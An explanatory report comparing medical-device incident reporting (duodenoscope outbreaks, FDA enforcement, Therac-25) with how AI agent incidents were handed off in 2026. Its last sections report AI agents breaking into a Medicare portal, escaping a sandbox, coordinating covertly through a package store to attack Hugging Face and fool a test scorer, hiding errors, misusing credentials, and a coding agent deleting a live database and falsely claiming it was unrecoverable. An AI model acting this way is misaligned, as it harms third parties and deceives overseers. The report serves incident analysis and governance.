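Suppose that on Monday 2 March 2026 an infusion pump delivers a painkiller too fast. The patient stops breathing and the staff revive him. The event was life-threatening, so it counts as a serious injury, and his nurse suspects the pump the same afternoon. If everyone then uses all the time the rules allow:

| Date | Days since the nurse suspected the pump | What happens |
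|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 0 | The hospital becomes aware |
| 16 March | 14 | The hospital reports to the manufacturer on the tenth work day |
| 15 April | 44 | The manufacturer reports to the FDA on the thirtieth calendar day |
| 1 January 2027 | 305 | The hospital's annual summary is due at the FDA |

When no federal holiday intervenes, the hospital's ten work days take 14 calendar days, and the manufacturer's 30 days bring the total to 44. If the nurse had suspected the pump on 21 December 2026, Christmas and New Year's Day would push the hospital's deadline to 6 January and the manufacturer's to 5 February, 46 days after the nurse first suspected it. Hospitals may also report to manufacturers on paper, and the time a letter spends in the post counts towards neither deadline unless the manufacturer has already heard about the event some other way.

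Several things can shorten the time before the FDA hears about an injury. The statute requires hospitals to report "as soon as practicable", with ten days as the maximum. If someone at the hospital phones the manufacturer's service department on 3 March and describes the injury, the manufacturer's 30 days start then, and it must report to the FDA by 2 April. If the manufacturer sees on 16 March that the pumps need urgent action to protect other patients, it must report by 23 March, day 21. If the hospital can't identify the manufacturer, it must report directly to the FDA by 16 March, so the FDA may hear about the injury a month sooner than if the manufacturer were known.

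If the patient had died, the hospital would have had to report to both the FDA and the manufacturer by 16 March. The FDA would then know within 14 days, a limit that Congress gave the government power to shorten. The manufacturer would still have to report by 15 April, so the FDA would have the hospital's account before the manufacturer reported on its investigation. After an injury, by contrast, the first account the FDA reads may come from the manufacturer, whose product is under suspicion. The manufacturer must include the information the hospital gave it, which limits what it can leave out, but the hospital's own summary may not reach the FDA until the following January.

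How much the 44 days matter depends on who can act in the meantime. The hospital can take the pump out of use on the first day, and the manufacturer can start work on day 14, but the regulator may not hear of the problem until day 44. In the earlier example of 500 deployers and 120 faults a year, about 5 more faults would occur in 14 days and about 14 in 44 days. A developer that could correct its model centrally would mainly need deployers to report to it quickly. The speed of the developer's own report to the regulator would matter more if the developer was slow to act, or if the same fault affected models from several developers and only a regulator could notice.

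### The European approach

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts the main duty on manufacturers and gives them less time than US law does. A manufacturer must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if someone died or suffered an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and within 2 days for a serious threat to public health. A manufacturer that heard about the pump on 16 March would have to report by 31 March at the latest, rather than by 15 April under US law.

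The regulation sets no such deadline for hospitals. It tells member states to encourage health professionals, users and patients to report suspected serious incidents to the authority, which must then make sure that the manufacturer is informed without delay. National law can go further. Germany, for example, requires professional users to report. Where a country only encourages reporting, the process depends on someone at the hospital choosing to report, because the manufacturer's 15 days don't begin until it learns of the incident. American hospitals were also free not to report in 1984, and about half of the problems in GAO's survey were never reported outside the hospital.

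## What has gone wrong between hospitals and manufacturers?

American hospitals have had to report deaths and serious injuries from medical devices since 1991, and many have failed to do so. The best-documented case involves the duodenoscope, a flexible tube that doctors pass down a patient's throat to find and treat digestive tract problems such as cancers and gallstones. Hospitals reuse each scope, so staff have to disinfect it after every procedure. Manufacturers had sealed one channel in newer models to keep contamination out, but the trade magazine MD+DI reported that these models were especially hard to clean.

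*Preventable Tragedies*, a January 2016 investigation by Democratic minority staff of the Senate health committee, counted at least 25 outbreaks of antibiotic-resistant infection from these scopes between 2012 and spring 2015, with at least 250 patients falling ill worldwide. An FDA document that surfaced afterwards pointed to more, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *FDA Document Suggests Higher Number of Duodenoscope Incidents Than Previously Reported* (2016). The FDA's own figure was as many as 350 patients at 41 medical centres, but that count starts in 2010 and includes people who had only been exposed to a contaminated scope.

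### Three years of duodenoscope infections

Senator Patty Murray's Senate staff found that Olympus, the leading manufacturer, knew by early 2013 of two laboratory reports that its scope could still harbour bacteria after cleaning. Olympus did not warn American hospitals until February 2015. Murray later said that 19 of the 25 outbreaks involved Olympus scopes, and that bacteria could remain even when a hospital followed the manufacturer's cleaning instructions.

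Hospitals had evidence too. At least 16 in the US had outbreaks linked to the scopes, and apparently none properly filed the required form, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hospitals failed to report outbreaks linked to tainted scopes, Senate report says*. Some told the manufacturer, but often months later. Investigators said Carolinas Medical Center in Charlotte told neither the manufacturer nor the FDA. One of its patients, Bill Warner, a 55-year-old truck driver, caught a resistant infection after a procedure in early 2013 and died that November.

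The FDA began investigating whether duodenoscopes spread bacteria between patients only in September 2013, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told it about an outbreak in Illinois. By then, eight outbreaks had started at American hospitals. Olympus and another manufacturer had sent the FDA five reports of outbreaks, but its staff found only one when they searched the database. The agency had also lost the report of an outbreak at a Pennsylvania hospital in late 2012, which could have been an early warning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why it took years for the FDA to warn about infections*.

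The FDA then took another 17 months to warn hospitals, during which at least 68 more patients caught infections. The warning came on 19 February 2015, after the newspaper had described an outbreak at the Ronald Reagan UCLA Medical Center that infected seven patients, three of whom died. By then, at least 195 patients had been infected at American hospitals. Olympus announced a recall and redesign in January 2016, two days after the Senate staff published their findings.

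The scope is the least invasive treatment for many patients, so a warning that hospitals cannot reliably clean it leaves doctors with a hard choice. That may explain some of the delay, but it can't explain why the FDA had to learn of the problem from the CDC.

The reports that did reach the FDA were often poor. The law lets a manufacturer write its own account of an injury that a hospital has described to it. The Senate staff found that Olympus understated the number of infected patients in some of its accounts and tried to blame the hospital's cleaning in others. Olympus told the press that it did not agree with all of the staff's conclusions. Even so, the case shows a weakness in having the manufacturer find the cause, because it has the most to lose if the cause is the design.

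### Why hospitals stayed silent

More than twenty years after the law took effect, many hospital employees did not know about the duty to report. The Senate staff described "a disconcerting lack of awareness that these reporting obligations even exist". This suggests that the FDA's decision in 1995 to drop compulsory staff training was a mistake.

Other hospitals knew something was wrong but wanted proof that the scope was the cause. At UMass Memorial Medical Center in Massachusetts, doctors found 14 patients with drug-resistant infections between September 2012 and April 2013, ten of whom had been treated with the scope. The hospital told Olympus and local health officials in February 2013. It did not file the federal form, a spokesman said, because tests of the scope had not found the same bacteria. Thomas Jefferson University Hospital in Philadelphia gave a similar reason for not reporting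 infections in eight patients. At Froedtert Hospital in Milwaukee, at least five patients tested positive starting in May 2013, and the hospital told the manufacturer in January 2014. Its spokeswoman said doctors had not definitely confirmed the scope as the source.

The law doesn't require confirmation, and ten infected patients who had all had the same procedure would seem to meet its low threshold easily. The negative results were also weak evidence, because a scope can test negative and still have bacteria inside, as Lawrence Muscarella, a medical safety expert, told the *Los Angeles Times*. The wholesaler could make the same mistake with its invoice agent. If a clerk reran a wrongly paid invoice and the agent paid it correctly, that would not rule out a fault in the agent, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

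Hospitals also had reasons to keep quiet. Muscarella thought that they feared publicity, and that some were reluctant to report because they had close relationships with manufacturers and had spent millions of dollars on equipment that might become unusable. This is one expert's opinion, and the Senate staff's findings suggest that ignorance of the rules was at least as common. Many hospitals also called local health officials, two contacted the CDC, and some eventually filed voluntary reports with the FDA, which doesn't fit well with concealment. But no single organisation collected all the reports, so nobody could easily see the pattern.

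The silence made the next outbreak harder to recognise. The Los Angeles Times reported that some hospitals took weeks to connect infections with the scope because they did not know that others had the same problem. A single resistant infection has many possible causes, and a doctor is much more likely to suspect the scope after hearing of another hospital's outbreak.

### Seventeen inspections

In December 2015 the FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals to see whether they followed the reporting rules. According to *User Facility MDR Inspections* (Moonan, 2016), the investigators acknowledged that this was a new effort for the agency, although some hospitals had received warning letters before.

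Accounts of the results differ because they count different things. King & Spalding's *FDA Identifies Fifteen Hospitals with Failures to Comply with User Facility Requirements* (2016), a law firm's note to clients, counts every hospital that received a Form 483, the list of possible violations that an inspector hands over at the end of a visit. A hospital can get one for lacking written procedures or proper files, even if it never missed a report. KFF Health News' *FDA Faults 12 Hospitals For Failing To Disclose Injuries, Deaths* counts only those that reported late or not at all:

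- Six hospitals failed to report both deaths and injuries properly.
- Five failed to report injuries on time.
- One, NewYork-Presbyterian, had an inspection that looked only at a death.

The other three of the 15 presumably had faults in their procedures or records. *FDA Targets 15 Hospitals Over Significant Deviations from Medical Device Reporting Regulation* (Brennan, 2016) gives a third figure, 11, for hospitals that failed to report deaths, but KFF Health News names only seven. Eleven is the number that failed to report injuries, so the two figures may have been mixed up.

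Some hospitals reported deaths late or not at all. An inspector at Massachusetts General Hospital, whose anaesthesia technology director had written about the new law in 1991, found delays of 10 and 18 months in reporting two deaths. At Huntington Memorial Hospital in California, a patient died after a duodenoscope procedure, and test results showed that the patient's infection was probably related to 14 others from contaminated scopes. The hospital did not report the death to the FDA or the manufacturer.

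Several hospitals disputed the findings. NewYork-Presbyterian said it had filed its reports as the regulations require. Advocate Lutheran General in Illinois said its review of ten deaths that the FDA had listed found no link to the superbug. UCLA said it had reported its scope cases promptly and that the FDA then wanted duplicates through a separate system. A Form 483 records an inspector's observations, not a final ruling, so these objections may have some merit.

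The FDA picked hospitals that had well-known safety problems, or where it had heard of an event but had no matching report from the hospital, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FDA working to enforce medical device adverse event reporting in hospitals* (2016). The figure of 12 out of 17 therefore can't be used to estimate the failure rate among hospitals in general. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, still believed the problem was widespread, because the agency received so few reports for the number of hospitals in the country.

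A clean inspection was also weak evidence that a hospital had reported properly. Carolinas Medical Center and Froedtert were the two hospitals that received no Form 483, yet the Senate staff had criticised one for never reporting its outbreak and the other for reporting it months late. King & Spalding note that the form does not list every possible violation. The inspectors may also have looked at different events from the Senate staff, or the hospitals may have improved before the inspections.

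Shuren admitted that the FDA "has not enforced the reporting requirements for hospital and other user facilities". He also said that the agency planned no action against the 17 beyond publishing its findings, and that he wanted to work with hospitals on a better system. King & Spalding expected more inspections and penalties, though it advises hospitals on compliance and has an interest in saying so. An FDA spokeswoman had said earlier that year that hospitals could face fines, but that she knew of no criminal prosecution for failing to report.

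### Late reports from manufacturers

Manufacturers file far more reports than hospitals do, supplying over 95% of those in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly manufacturers' reports arrive. It covered every initial manufacturer report the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022, and compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

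| Time from the manufacturer's notice to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |
| Total | 4,432,548 | |

Headlines that nearly a third of reports were late are based on the sum of the last three rows. The paper's wording, quoted in Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025), is that these reports were "not demonstrably" within the deadline. Based on the manufacturers' own dates, about 600,000 reports were certainly late, or 16% of the reports with usable dates. Two-thirds of those late reports took more than six months.

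The late reports covered 1,004 deaths, 198,051 injuries and 401,442 malfunctions. These made up about 7% of all death reports, 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports, so manufacturers seem to have reported deaths more promptly. The comparison is shaky because manufacturers often classify deaths as injuries or malfunctions, according to the trade outlet MedTech Dive's account of the same paper. Late reports were more common for riskier types of device. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% were late in the FDA's highest risk class, compared with 6.9% in its lowest.

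Three manufacturers accounted for 54.8% of all late reports: Becton Dickinson with 25.2%, Medtronic with 19.5% and Dentsply with 10.1%. Thirteen devices, including infusion pumps and glucose monitors, accounted for about half. But companies with few reports tended to be late more often than companies with many. Medical Device Network, another trade outlet, gives the average rate of late reporting per manufacturer as 23.4%, which is higher than the rate for all reports together. Action against the three companies could therefore remove most of the late reports and still leave many small manufacturers missing the deadline.

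Becton Dickinson explained that, after an inspection in March 2020, it went back through 2 million service records dating from 2018 and reported events it found there. The company said that these were not delayed reports of customer complaints. That may be true, but a service record means that somebody at the company had heard about the machine, and under Part 803 any employee's knowledge can start the reporting period. As in GAO's 1984 survey, some of the safety evidence went to the repair department, and the people who handled it do not seem to have recognised it as reportable.

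Other late reports are harder to excuse. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of the total, or about 42,000 reports. Its manufacturer had sent a steady flow of reports on time, then sent all the late ones in the month it issued a recall. Everhart said in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) that such bunching suggests manufacturers "might be sitting on this information", though "maybe not in a nefarious way". They may also have been checking the facts, but the rules let them submit an incomplete report if they explain the gaps.

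Everhart and colleagues could not tell why reports were late or whether the delays harmed anyone. They also relied on dates that the manufacturers supplied. A company that recorded a later date than the true one would appear to have reported on time, so the real share of late reports could be higher.

A more important limit for the division of duties is that this research measures delay only from when the manufacturer hears about an event. If a hospital took a year to tell the manufacturer about a death and the manufacturer told the FDA 29 days later, the report counts as on time. If the hospital never told the manufacturer, the event does not appear at all. The 71% therefore describes only reporting from manufacturers to the FDA. For the earlier stage, from the patient to the manufacturer, there is nothing comparable to GAO's survey of the 1980s.

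### What the Therac-25 hospitals were told

A manufacturer can receive a report promptly and still fail to warn its other customers. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Eleven were in use, five in the US and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened, including how AECL answered each hospital.

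| Overdose | What AECL told the hospital or its users |
|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, 3 June 1985 | The fault that the hospital's physicist asked about was not possible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, 26 July 1985 | A small switch had failed; after changing it, AECL told users that the machine was safer |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | An overdose was impossible, and no other incidents had occurred |
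| Tyler, Texas, 21 March 1986 | An overdose was impossible, no other accidents had occurred, and the hospital might have an electrical problem |
| Tyler, 11 April 1986 | AECL recommended a temporary fix to all users after the software fault came to light |
| Yakima, 17 January 1987 | AECL announced changes to the machine, including new hardware protection |

AECL's statements to Yakima and Tyler about other accidents were untrue. AECL had itself investigated the Hamilton overdose, and the patient from Marietta had sued the company in October 1985, four months before it wrote to Yakima. The staff at Tyler looked for an electrical problem, found none, and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it overdosed another patient, Verdon Kidd, who died on 1 May. If the staff had known about three earlier suspected overdoses, they might well have kept the machine off.

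AECL may have believed that there had been no similar accidents. It had blamed the Hamilton accident on a switch that it had since changed, and nobody admitted until much later that the machine had injured the patient in Marietta. But a hospital that asks whether anyone else has had the same trouble also needs to hear about possible matches, because the manufacturer's theory of the cause may be wrong. AECL's theory about Hamilton was wrong, and the real fault was probably in the software.

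The hospitals could have compared notes directly, and Tim Still, a physicist at the Marietta clinic, tried. He told colleagues and a professional organisation about his suspicions. According to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Fatal Dose*, he then received what he called an intimidating phone call from AECL, telling him that such talk was libel unless he had proof. This is Still's account of a private call, but it shows how a demand for proof can stop a warning when only the manufacturer has the means to prove anything.

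Matters improved once hospitals had other ways to pass on what they knew. According to the Online Ethics Center, the hospital in Tyler told the FDA about its first accident, although hospitals then had no duty to report. AECL filed its own report on 15 April 1986, after the hospital's second accident. In its first letter to users, AECL told them to remove the up-arrow key from the keyboard and cover the contact with electrical tape, according to the teaching site Computing Cases. On 2 May the FDA declared the machine defective and the letter inadequate, and it made AECL write again with details of the defect and the hazard. Without those details, hospitals would have had little reason to think that removing the key was vital to patients' safety.

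That August the users held the first meeting of their own group. The following February, AECL announced new hardware protection after discussions with both the FDA and the users. The temporary fix had not made the machine safe, since the second overdose at Yakima happened nine months after it.

Leveson points out in *Safeware* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. The evidence comes from lawsuits, letters and government records, which are good sources for what AECL wrote to a hospital but much weaker ones for what AECL's staff believed. The accidents also predate the hospitals' reporting duty and much of modern software safety practice. But AECL could still give Yakima and Tyler the same answers today, because a duty to report to a regulator does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to tell one customer about another's suspicions.

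### Five kinds of failure

Information got lost at five different points in these cases, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

| What went wrong | Example | Remedies aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recognised the device as the cause | A technician in Marietta told a burned patient that the machine could not have burned her | Searching health records for patterns |
| The hospital suspected the device but did not report it | Thomas Jefferson waited for a positive test | Training, inspections, a link to Medicare |
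| The report was late or incomplete | Olympus understated the number of infected patients | Penalties, compulsory dates, reports sent straight to the regulator |
| The manufacturer knew but did not tell other users | AECL told Yakima that there had been no other incidents | User groups, warnings that a regulator can order |
| The regulator had the report but could not find it | FDA staff found one of five reports on duodenoscopes | Device identifiers, a better database |

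Tighter deadlines, the most obvious reform, address only the third row. Reporting in five days instead of ten would not have helped a doctor who had not suspected the scope, or an FDA official who could not find the report. The failures also compound. If half of all events got past each of the first three points (an invented figure), only one in eight would be properly reported to the regulator.

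### Which remedies have worked?

The FDA has tried to get better reports from fewer hospitals. Hospitals in its Medical Product Safety Network (MedSun) volunteer to report device problems, including ones the law does not require them to report. MedSun is close to the sample of hospitals that GAO proposed in the 1980s. Fewer hospitals are easier to train and to question about their reports.

There is little evidence that membership in MedSun, a voluntary reporting network, makes a hospital reliable. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston was a member, yet it was among the seven hospitals that the FDA faulted over deaths. Its director of risk management told an inspector that it kept no files other than its MedSun reports, so there was no record of how it had decided which events to leave out. One hospital isn't enough to discredit the whole network, but staff there may have come to treat the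 voluntary programme as a substitute for the legal duty to report.

A more ambitious remedy is active surveillance, in which a regulator or researcher searches health records and insurance claims for signs of trouble instead of waiting for reports. It is the only remedy in the table that helps when nobody suspects the device. If every claim recorded which model of scope the doctor had used, a search could reveal a cluster of infections linked to one model, even if each hospital had seen only one case.

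It would also solve a problem with the existing database, which records events but not how often people use a device. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a 2026 analysis of reports on a heart treatment, could not compare the risks of competing products for this reason. A device may have many reports because it is dangerous or just because it is widely used. Claims data would supply the number of procedures. An AI developer that serves its model over an interface can already count the equivalent, the number of runs.

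Active surveillance depends on knowing which device each patient had. Congress passed a law in 2007 requiring a unique identifier for every device, and manufacturers began marking the most critical ones in 2014. Progress then stalled over who would record the identifiers. The American Hospital Association supported the identifiers but objected to putting them on insurance claims, and asked who would pay to reprogram hospitals' billing systems. The officials who run Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, also raised concerns about costs and risks to claims processing. Supporters, including the insurer Aetna, replied that the health system would eventually save money by removing harmful devices sooner.

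Both sides had a point about the costs, but those costs would have fallen on hospitals and Medicare, while much of the benefit would have gone to patients elsewhere. The same problem discouraged hospitals from reporting in 1984. In 2016 the FDA was asking whether to keep, change or end the hospitals' reporting duty once active surveillance was working (Hospital Network, 2016). The duty is still in force. In March 2025 a *BMJ* editorial published alongside the research by Everhart and colleagues was still calling for "essential" support for active surveillance, as quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. It remains a reasonable guess that active surveillance would have caught the duodenoscope infections earlier.

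Medicare could also put pressure on hospitals directly by making device reporting a condition of payment, which few hospitals could ignore. A weaker link between reporting and payment already exists. King & Spalding warned that breaking the reporting rules could affect a hospital's accreditation by the Joint Commission, a private body whose approval many hospitals use to qualify for Medicare. That risk evidently did not prevent the lapses of 2012 to 2015. A stronger link would probably produce more reports, but a hospital that fears for its income might send in every doubtful case, and the FDA had trouble finding the reports it already had. A stronger link also would not help with events that staff never connect with a device.

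Everhart and colleagues suggested that the FDA use its existing powers against manufacturers, from warning letters to product seizures and prosecution. They also proposed requiring every report to include the date of notice and publishing the names of the manufacturers with the most late reports. Requiring the date looks like the easiest improvement, and it is needed because 685,094 reports had no usable date and nobody can enforce a deadline without knowing when the reporting period began.

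The best evidence that any of this works comes from Becton Dickinson, which filed roughly 151,000 reports late. If its account is right, one inspection led it to search 2 million service records, and that search produced a large part of those reports. The events had been in its files for up to two years. An inspector with access to a company's records can apparently uncover much that a reporting deadline has not, though by then the information is old. Everhart made the same complaint about the large batches of late reports, which the FDA "can't really stop" until after they happen.

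Inspections depend on staff, and in February 2025 the US government laid off about 180 people from the FDA's device centre, though it later reinstated some of them. Everhart expected the cuts to fall mostly on staff who monitor devices already in use, because manufacturers' fees help pay for those who review new ones.

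## Where have handoffs failed with AI agents?

Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the Australian government tabled in parliament in November 2026, give an unusually full record of a failed handoff with an AI agent. They concern an OpenAI agent that broke into a government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had trained the agent and was also running it, so it was both developer and deployer. The failed handoff was to an affected third party, Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

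### The Medicare breach, day by day

OpenAI's research team had set the agent to look into public spending on medicine, according to Coker (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on the tabled documents, describes how the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent then found that it could use a public page to run instructions on the Medicare statistics server without a password, and it retrieved non-public data.

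| Date in Australia | Days since the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | 0 | The agent enters the portal (still 18 June in the US) |
| 12 August | 54 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September, 2.42am | 83 | OpenAI emails an address where the public can send Services Australia security tips |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | 84 | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
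| 14 September | 87 | Staff begin testing whether the weakness is real |
| 15 September | 88 | They confirm it, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre receives a report |
| 19 September | 92 | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach |
| 22 September | 95 | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | 97 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese speaks about the breach at a press conference |

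The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The date of 22 September comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relies on reporting by the *Guardian*.

Of the 92 days before the Prime Minister's office knew, up to 54 passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, 29 between OpenAI's internal record and its email to the government, and 9 inside the Australian government. Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government and did so in an unacceptable way (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). But possibly more than half of the delay came before OpenAI had anything to report. It found the breach only because it was rereading old runs after a separate incident in July. Services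 Australia seems not to have noticed the intrusion until the email arrived.

OpenAI waited 29 days because it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Several American hospitals made the same mistake with duodenoscopes when they waited for a positive test before reporting. The US rules for device manufacturers address this problem by letting companies file an incomplete report if they explain what is missing.

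Those rules give a manufacturer 30 calendar days to report a serious injury, and OpenAI would have met that deadline because it took 29. The 5-day deadline for urgent dangers fits this case better, because the server was still vulnerable and only Services Australia could fix it. Five work days from 12 August would have ended on 19 August, about three weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

### What the email got wrong

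The email itself was informative. OpenAI's security team described how the model had got in, what it had read, and a small test file it had created on the server. The team had found no evidence that the model saw patient records or personal information, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

But the email was about a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for outsiders who think they have found one, so Services Australia handled it as a report of a possible weakness. On 14 September, the agency's head of information security told other executives about "a potential vulnerability" while his team checked whether it existed. OpenAI's agent had already used it in June. If the email had opened with news of a break-in, the staff who found it on Friday afternoon would probably not have waited until Monday to do the first validation.

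In OpenAI's defense, it used the channel Services Australia provides for such reports. The agency checked that channel only once a day, and news of the breach took another eight days to reach the Prime Minister's office. The agency also waited 12 days to accept OpenAI's offer of more information.

Still, OpenAI had other ways to reach the government. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September, and Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI was also involved in building a large data centre outside Sydney. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild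 trust* (2026).

The direct harm seems to have been small because the portal holds no sensitive patient information. If the agent had reached medical records, the people affected would have waited just as long for a warning.

### Hugging Face and the warnings inside OpenAI

The July incident that prompted OpenAI's search was a much larger break-in at Hugging Face, a site where AI developers store and share models, data and code. OpenAI was again both developer and deployer. Its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security weaknesses, in an environment meant to have no internet access. They escaped through Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI kept for its agents.

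Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used Artifactory as a secret message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

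People at OpenAI had seen parts of this earlier. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists the warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found agents using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
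- On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July.

The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that each team saw the agents' activity as a different kind of problem. A researcher might notice odd behaviour in a test, a security tool might flag a suspicious connection, and an infrastructure team might find a broken service. None of these observations alone suggested that hundreds of agents were working together.

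This handoff failed within a single company. US medical device law treats a hospital as knowing whatever its nurses know, even if they tell nobody. A similar rule for developers would have counted the on-call staff's discovery on 27 June as OpenAI's knowledge, and someone would have had to write down why the run could continue. The decision might still have been the same, because the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face.

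OpenAI made one handoff quickly. On 6 July, a day after finding the damage to Artifactory, it reported the weakness to JFrog, which makes the software. This was an ordinary bug report from a customer to a supplier, a process familiar to both security teams and suppliers. But the report covered the software and not the agents, which soon got out through a different flaw in Artifactory.

### How the two companies found the connection

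The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected an intruder and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried that the attacker might have reached its data.

On 19 July, a new alert led OpenAI's staff to examine what their agents had been doing. The next day, they found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two, because its investigators had found that the intruder took them. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its evidence. OpenAI announced its part in the breach on 21 July.

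Hugging Face knew what had happened to its systems, and OpenAI had the transcripts that explained why. The companies had a general conversation on 17 July but did not connect the transcripts to the incident. Once they had a list of stolen keys, they made the connection within a day, because either company could check the list against its own records.

The main weakness in this account is that most of it comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues studied how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's investigation and response. They took no payment and report no important redactions apart from a few marked places. But nobody independent has confirmed who at OpenAI knew what in June, which matters most for a study of handoffs. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI also reported the breach to the EU's AI Office,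 which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

### Searching old logs

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched the records of billions of agent runs from earlier training and evaluation, where it found the Medicare breach.

OpenAI published six further cases on 16 September, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). All six involved unreleased models. They included models that hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). OpenAI also introduced an internal process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). After what happened on 27 June, this process may prove more useful than the public reports.

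OpenAI disclosed four more cases on 16 October, involving financial, medical and government data, and rated two of them critical. This brought the published total to 19, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The public therefore typically heard about an incident three to five months after it happened. Anthropic had a similar delay, finding an incident from January only in August, when it searched its own transcripts.

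The closest parallel to the OpenAI case among medical devices is Becton Dickinson's late search of its own service records. In both cases, the company had the evidence in its files all along. OpenAI's files were more detailed, because a transcript records each of the agent's actions, while a service record may contain only a technician's note.

The tiny rate of nineteen cases in billions of runs is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave, because the count depends on what OpenAI searched for, how well the search worked and which cases it chose to publish. The search also covered only OpenAI's own training and evaluation, so it would not have found an agent doing something similar at a customer's business in May.

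### When the model and the agent belong to different firms

The wholesaler and its AI supplier are separate companies, so a case involving two firms would be more relevant to them. In May 2026, the cybersecurity firm Irregular was testing Google's Gemini models when they got onto the open internet and broke into the servers of three companies, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). The models reportedly took no information. Google was the developer, and Irregular was the deployer because it was using the models in its own test.

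*Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes the breaches to a mistake in how Irregular had configured the test. That mistake explains how Gemini reached the internet, but not fully why the models then attacked computers unrelated to the test. Irregular could correct the configuration, but only Google could train Gemini to check more carefully whether a target was part of the exercise. When a failure has a cause on each side, each company can honestly regard it as mostly the other's problem.

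According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. The newspaper published its report in mid-September, so Google had apparently known since around late July, about two months after the breaches. Other developers had already disclosed similar incidents by then. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was one of the few that had not disclosed a security lapse.

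To assess this handoff fully, we would need to know when Irregular noticed the breaches, when it told Google and when the three companies found out. Irregular is also an unusual deployer. As Google's testing partner, it has every reason to tell Google about strange behaviour, because its work is to find it. A wholesaler that only wants its invoices paid has less reason to report it.

A better-known case from July 2025 is closer to ordinary business use. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He wrote on social media that the agent had deleted his live database after he had told it to make no changes. The agent also told him he could not restore the data, which turned out to be false. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised within days and announced that Replit would automatically keep test databases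 separate from live ones.

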